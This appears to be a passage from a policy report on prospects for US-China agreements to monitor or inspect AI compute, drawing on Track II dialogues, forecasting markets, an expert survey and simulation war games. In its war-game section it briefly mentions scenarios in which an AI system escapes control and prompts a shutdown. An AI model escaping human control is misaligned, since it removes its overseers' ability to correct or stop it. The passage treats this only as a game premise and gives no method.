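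The understanding also has not developed into anything inspectors could verify. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* proposed building on it with an official dialogue about military AI. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is no easier to verify.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that talks the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held since 2019 helped prepare the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting achieved little, and the unofficial talks could not give the two delegations a common agenda.

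Counting only successes exaggerates the influence of Track II, much as studying only concluded treaties exaggerates how readily states accept inspection. Unofficial talks cover almost every subject, and nobody appears to have counted how many of the proposals discussed in them had no effect.

Governments sometimes use these talks to test ideas. After China cut off military contacts in 2022, Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, had ideas for restoring them floated in Track II meetings. Officials took the ideas back into formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed to resume contact in 2023. A suggestion at an unofficial meeting may therefore be a professor's own idea or one a government is testing, and readers of the resulting text usually cannot tell which. The ideas Beran described also asked little of either government, since they concerned who should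 talk, at what level and about what. The AI incident channel asks about as little. It was still only a proposal before the September summit, when Lim and Kok (2026) described it in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

### Willing participants and absent governments

People who think the whole subject is a trap seldom attend Track II meetings. If China had 400 specialists who could plausibly join a dialogue on verification, and a meeting needed 15 of them, organisers could fill every Chinese seat with people who favoured letting foreigners monitor Chinese chips even if only 5% of the specialists, or 20 people, held that view. The meeting might produce the same statement if 50% held it. Readers could learn from the statement that supporters exist, but very little about how many there are or whether anyone in power listens to them.

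The Chinese signatories may be unusual. Chan writes that fear of AI as a threat to human survival is not central to Chinese policymaking, whereas the IDAIS scientists put it at the centre of several statements. He sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, especially in cybersecurity. The London declaration was about that kind of threat, so it may be closer to official thinking than the Venice one, though it has less to do with monitoring.

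Changes in regular participants' views may be more informative than their agreement, because the same selection applies each year. Shanahan says that his Chinese counterparts have recently begun to argue that AI is too important not to discuss, even though China is not at parity in some areas. If that attitude spread to the government, it would weaken Kimmel's prediction that Beijing will wait until it has caught up. But this is one American's impression, and it concerns only willingness to talk.

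American support for these dialogues may be weakening. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration engages with them less than its predecessors did. Scott Kennedy, who runs an economics dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said such dialogues need some support from both governments to work and cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

Scientists acting outside government have occasionally arranged real monitoring. In 1986 a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, and American scientists installed them that summer. Two years later the governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Both projects needed the approval of Gorbachev, then the Soviet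 leader. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a trial in which American and Chinese engineers fitted the same meters to one data centre in each country. The data centres could be small and run nothing secret, but each government would have to let the other's engineers in.

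## Numerical forecasts and simulation exercises

Track II texts do not estimate how likely governments are to adopt their recommendations. Members of forecasting platforms publish probabilities, but nearly all their questions are about AI agreements in general, and only one appears to be about compute monitoring.

### Questions about a treaty

Metaculus members enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. One question on the platform, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is whether the United States and China will have signed such a treaty before given years. A second, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), is the same, except that both countries must be party to the treaty, which normally requires ratification as well as a signature.

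At one point in 2025, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects forecasting questions, 26 forecasters gave signature by 2030 a 26% chance, while 22 gave membership 16%. For 2035, the figures were 40% and 25%. Membership was a little over 60% as likely as signature by either date, which gives a rough idea of how often forecasters expect signature to lead to membership. Timing may explain some of the gap, since two governments that signed in late 2029 would be unlikely to ratify by the deadline.

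In January 2025, 19 forecasters put the chance of signature at 35% by 2030 and 71% by 2040. Both estimates later fell, the 2040 one to 50%. The group was so small that a few new forecasters could account for much of the change.

Both questions would apparently count a treaty that "controls" AI development without letting anyone check compliance. A third question, "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?", apparently would too. It stood at 9% on Metaculus on 4 June 2026, with 144 forecasters, by far the most of the three. Its title doesn't specify whether a joint statement would count as an agreement.

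The only question on monitoring itself is on Manifold, where people bet play money and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The rule in *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* requires both countries to sign an AI treaty by 2030 that involves "hardware-enabled mechanisms", a broad term for chip-level monitoring and enforcement. The treaty can be non-binding, and an agreement just to develop such features would be enough. The question's creator will judge doubtful cases. On 9 May 2026 the price implied a 34% chance, apparently based on bets by three people.

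That figure is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus ones, because a treaty that monitors AI through chips cannot be more likely than a treaty that controls or monitors AI by any means. Manifold's rule may be looser because it admits non-binding texts, but the small number of bettors probably explains the discrepancy better.

The market is based on *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, an article by the forecaster Alvin Ånestrand, who puts the same event at about 15%. He started from Metaculus's July 2025 forecast of a 19% chance of treaty membership by 2030, so his estimate implies a roughly 79% chance that such a treaty would involve chip features. He raises his estimate to about 30% if tamper-evident chips, which show whether anyone has interfered with them, are available by 2029.

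Ånestrand also gives about a 50% chance that tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030. Half of 30% is already 15%, which leaves almost no probability for a treaty signed before the hardware exists, although he suggests that a treaty might call for joint work to develop it. He admits that his numbers are largely intuition. They also do not show that building the hardware would double the chance of a treaty, because governments that already want a treaty are the most likely to pay for the hardware.

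### Comparing different deadlines

Another market, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, implied a 23% chance in March 2026 of a moratorium by the end of 2033. Compute monitoring is one of several kinds of enforcement that would satisfy its rule. An American-led coalition could also meet the rule without China's consent if it threatened to enforce the halt against countries outside the coalition.

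These forecasts cover different lengths of time, so the headline percentages are misleading side by side. If P is the chance that something happens within t years, and the chance is the same every year, the yearly chance is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/t).

A 9% chance over the 2.6 years from June 2026 to the start of 2029 is equivalent to 3.6% a year. In the table, "by 2030" means before 1 January 2030.

| Event | Platform and date | People | Chance by deadline | Chance per year |
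|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | Metaculus, 2025 | 26 | 26% | About 6–7% |
| Both states are party to such a treaty by 2030 | Metaculus, 2025 | 22 | 16% | About 3–4% |
| The two states agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 144 | 9% | About 4% |
| Both states sign a treaty involving chip features by 2030 | Manifold, May 2026 | 3 | 34% | About 11% |
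| A moratorium on the most advanced AI by the end of 2033 | Manifold, March 2026 | 9 | 23% | About 3% |

The 9%, 16% and 23% forecasts imply about the same chance per year. But they describe different events, and a moratorium should be considerably less likely than a treaty of any kind, so at least one group of forecasters is probably wrong. All the figures predate the Hugging Face breach, the incident channel and the Shenzhen summit.

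A percentage on a market page may not be anyone's forecast. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* showed a 25% chance of a joint official commitment to a specific safety test by the end of 2027, although apparently nobody had placed a bet. An automated system wrote the explanation beneath it, which gives reasons for a probability of 7%.

These forecasters have little track record to judge them by. Eleven people on Metaculus put the chance of a US-China AI treaty in 2025 at 1%, and there was none, but that was an easy question. Other platforms have asked about trade. Good Judgment Open's *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025) was about tariffs and export controls, and a question on the betting site Polymarket, reproduced in Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?*, was about looser American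 controls on AI technology. RAND has closed its forecasting platform. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters about AI, does not appear to have published a question on a US-China agreement.

### A survey that asked about verification

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how likely it was that a multilateral treaty with binding obligations on frontier AI would be in force by 2035 and include "a verification or enforcement mechanism beyond voluntary reporting". It gave the IAEA's safeguards as the comparison. Respondents chose one of five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

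This question comes closer to inspection than any of the Metaculus questions, but a treaty could qualify without the United States, China or Russia joining it. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, in which Brandt and Segal published the results, gives no figure for the answers in its text.

The survey also asked respondents to rate how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that all major countries followed common rules with enforcement. The average of the 362 responses was 32, and more than 80% were below 50. These scores are not probabilities of a treaty, since a respondent might choose 32 while expecting several weak arrangements and no inspectors. The largest group thought that a binding multilateral agreement, if one emerged, would most likely come from a US-China deal, which CFR calls "a dim prospect".

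More than 70% of respondents said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have little effect. Just over half thought that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance, so their answers depended on the kind of crisis. Chatham House could cite the accident result in support of its argument about crises, but "more coherent" could mean anything from a hotline to an inspectorate, and the survey closed a month before the Hugging Face breach.

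CFR recruited respondents from its own members and partner institutes. Among those who described themselves, 84% lived in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, and only 22% worked in universities or research institutions. The survey is useful for learning what well-connected Americans expect, but not what Beijing would accept.

### From an agreement to inspection: an illustration

Someone who wants a probability of inspection has to build it from forecasts of something broader. One way is to multiply three chances:

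P(inspection) = P(agreement) × P(limits compute, given an agreement) × P(includes inspection, given an agreement that limits compute).

Only the first input here, the chance of an AI treaty, has a published estimate, and this exercise uses Metaculus's 16%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI treaty has a 40% chance of limiting compute and that a treaty that limits compute has a 30% chance of including on-site inspection. The chance of all three is then 0.16 × 0.40 × 0.30, or 1.9%. The table changes one factor at a time and then all three together.

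| Factor | Low value | High value | Result with low value | Result with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 9% | 26% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Limits compute | 20% | 80% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Includes inspection | 10% | 80% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| All three | As above | As above | 0.2% | 17% |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the least understood factors matter most. Here, those are the second and third, and the platforms have almost no forecasts of either. Adding one good question about the treaty's terms would help more than recruiting many more forecasters for the existing treaty question.

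The last two chances must also be conditional. Most AI agreements, like the incident channel, will have no inspectors, so a forecaster who looked at all AI agreements would put the third factor close to zero. A cap on compute is different because each government would fear hidden violations by the other. That fear could raise the third factor towards Ånestrand's 79% for chip features, but it could also lower the first factor if governments insist on inspection and then fail to agree on it.

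The multiplication also leaves out inspection without a cap, for instance visits to confirm a voluntary list of data centres. If 5% of the agreements that do not limit compute included visits of this kind, the total would rise to

0.16 × (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 2.4%.

Including milder kinds of compute monitoring, such as location reports from chips, would raise that figure. If the arrangement had a 52% chance of lasting ten years in good order, as Plan A's analysis implies for its agreement, the chance of lasting inspection would be about 1.2%. These results are not forecasts, because other reasonable values would give much higher or lower figures.

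### Players in the roles of governments

In a simulation exercise, people play the roles of governments or companies while the organisers describe events and decide the outcome of each move. These exercises can show people bargaining over an agreement's terms, which the platforms' questions mostly don't cover.

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI. Gruetzemacher (2024) lists recurring themes from play, including international agreements, challenges to the robustness of those agreements, and unexpected crises that sharply change the course of AI. So players do reach agreements, but then have trouble relying on them. The list doesn't show how often players reach agreements, though, and those agreements may not include verification.

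RAND's Day After AGI exercises are meant instead to help the United States prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes participants facing an acute crisis for American national or economic security and working out its implications in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. It mentions no team playing China. Such an exercise might show whether American participants would recommend offering inspections to China, but it could not show how China would reply.

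Kokotajlo's war games come closest to an estimate of how often governments might agree. Players agreed to a shutdown quite often, though not usually, and mostly after an AI system had escaped control. But a shutdown is simpler to agree to than years of inspection.

Games have a particular weakness as a test of whether a demonstrated danger would lead governments to accept monitoring. The organiser announces that an AI has escaped, and every player knows it is true. Real governments would first argue about what had happened and who was to blame, as they did over the origin of Covid-19. Each might suspect the other of staging the escape to gain access to its data centres.

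The players are another weakness. People who spend a day playing a game about AI catastrophe are probably more worried about it than the average official, and an American playing Xi Jinping relies on an American's idea of Xi. Players give up nothing real when they open an imaginary data centre to inspectors, and they do not have to win a Senate vote or overrule a security ministry. The organisers also decide how well verification works. If they rule that a power meter catches every violation and leaks no secrets, they remove the main reason governments have historically given for refusing monitoring, and repeating the game with the same assumptions does not correct for this.

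Games are more useful for identifying obstacles to an agreement. Two teams that both want a deal may discover that neither will declare its chips first, or that they lack a shared definition of an AI chip. Negotiators could prepare for both problems. A game that continues after the signing can also show which ambiguous events the players treat as cheating.

Organisers could learn more by varying one condition at random. Suppose they ran 40 games, 20 with the two countries nearly level and 20 with a large American lead, and the teams accepted inspection in 12 of the first group and 5 of the second. The difference, 35 percentage points, is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. The result would be some evidence that near-parity makes people in those roles more willing to accept inspection, and better evidence if former Chinese officials had played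 the Chinese side. It would not show that real governments near parity have a 60% chance of accepting inspectors.
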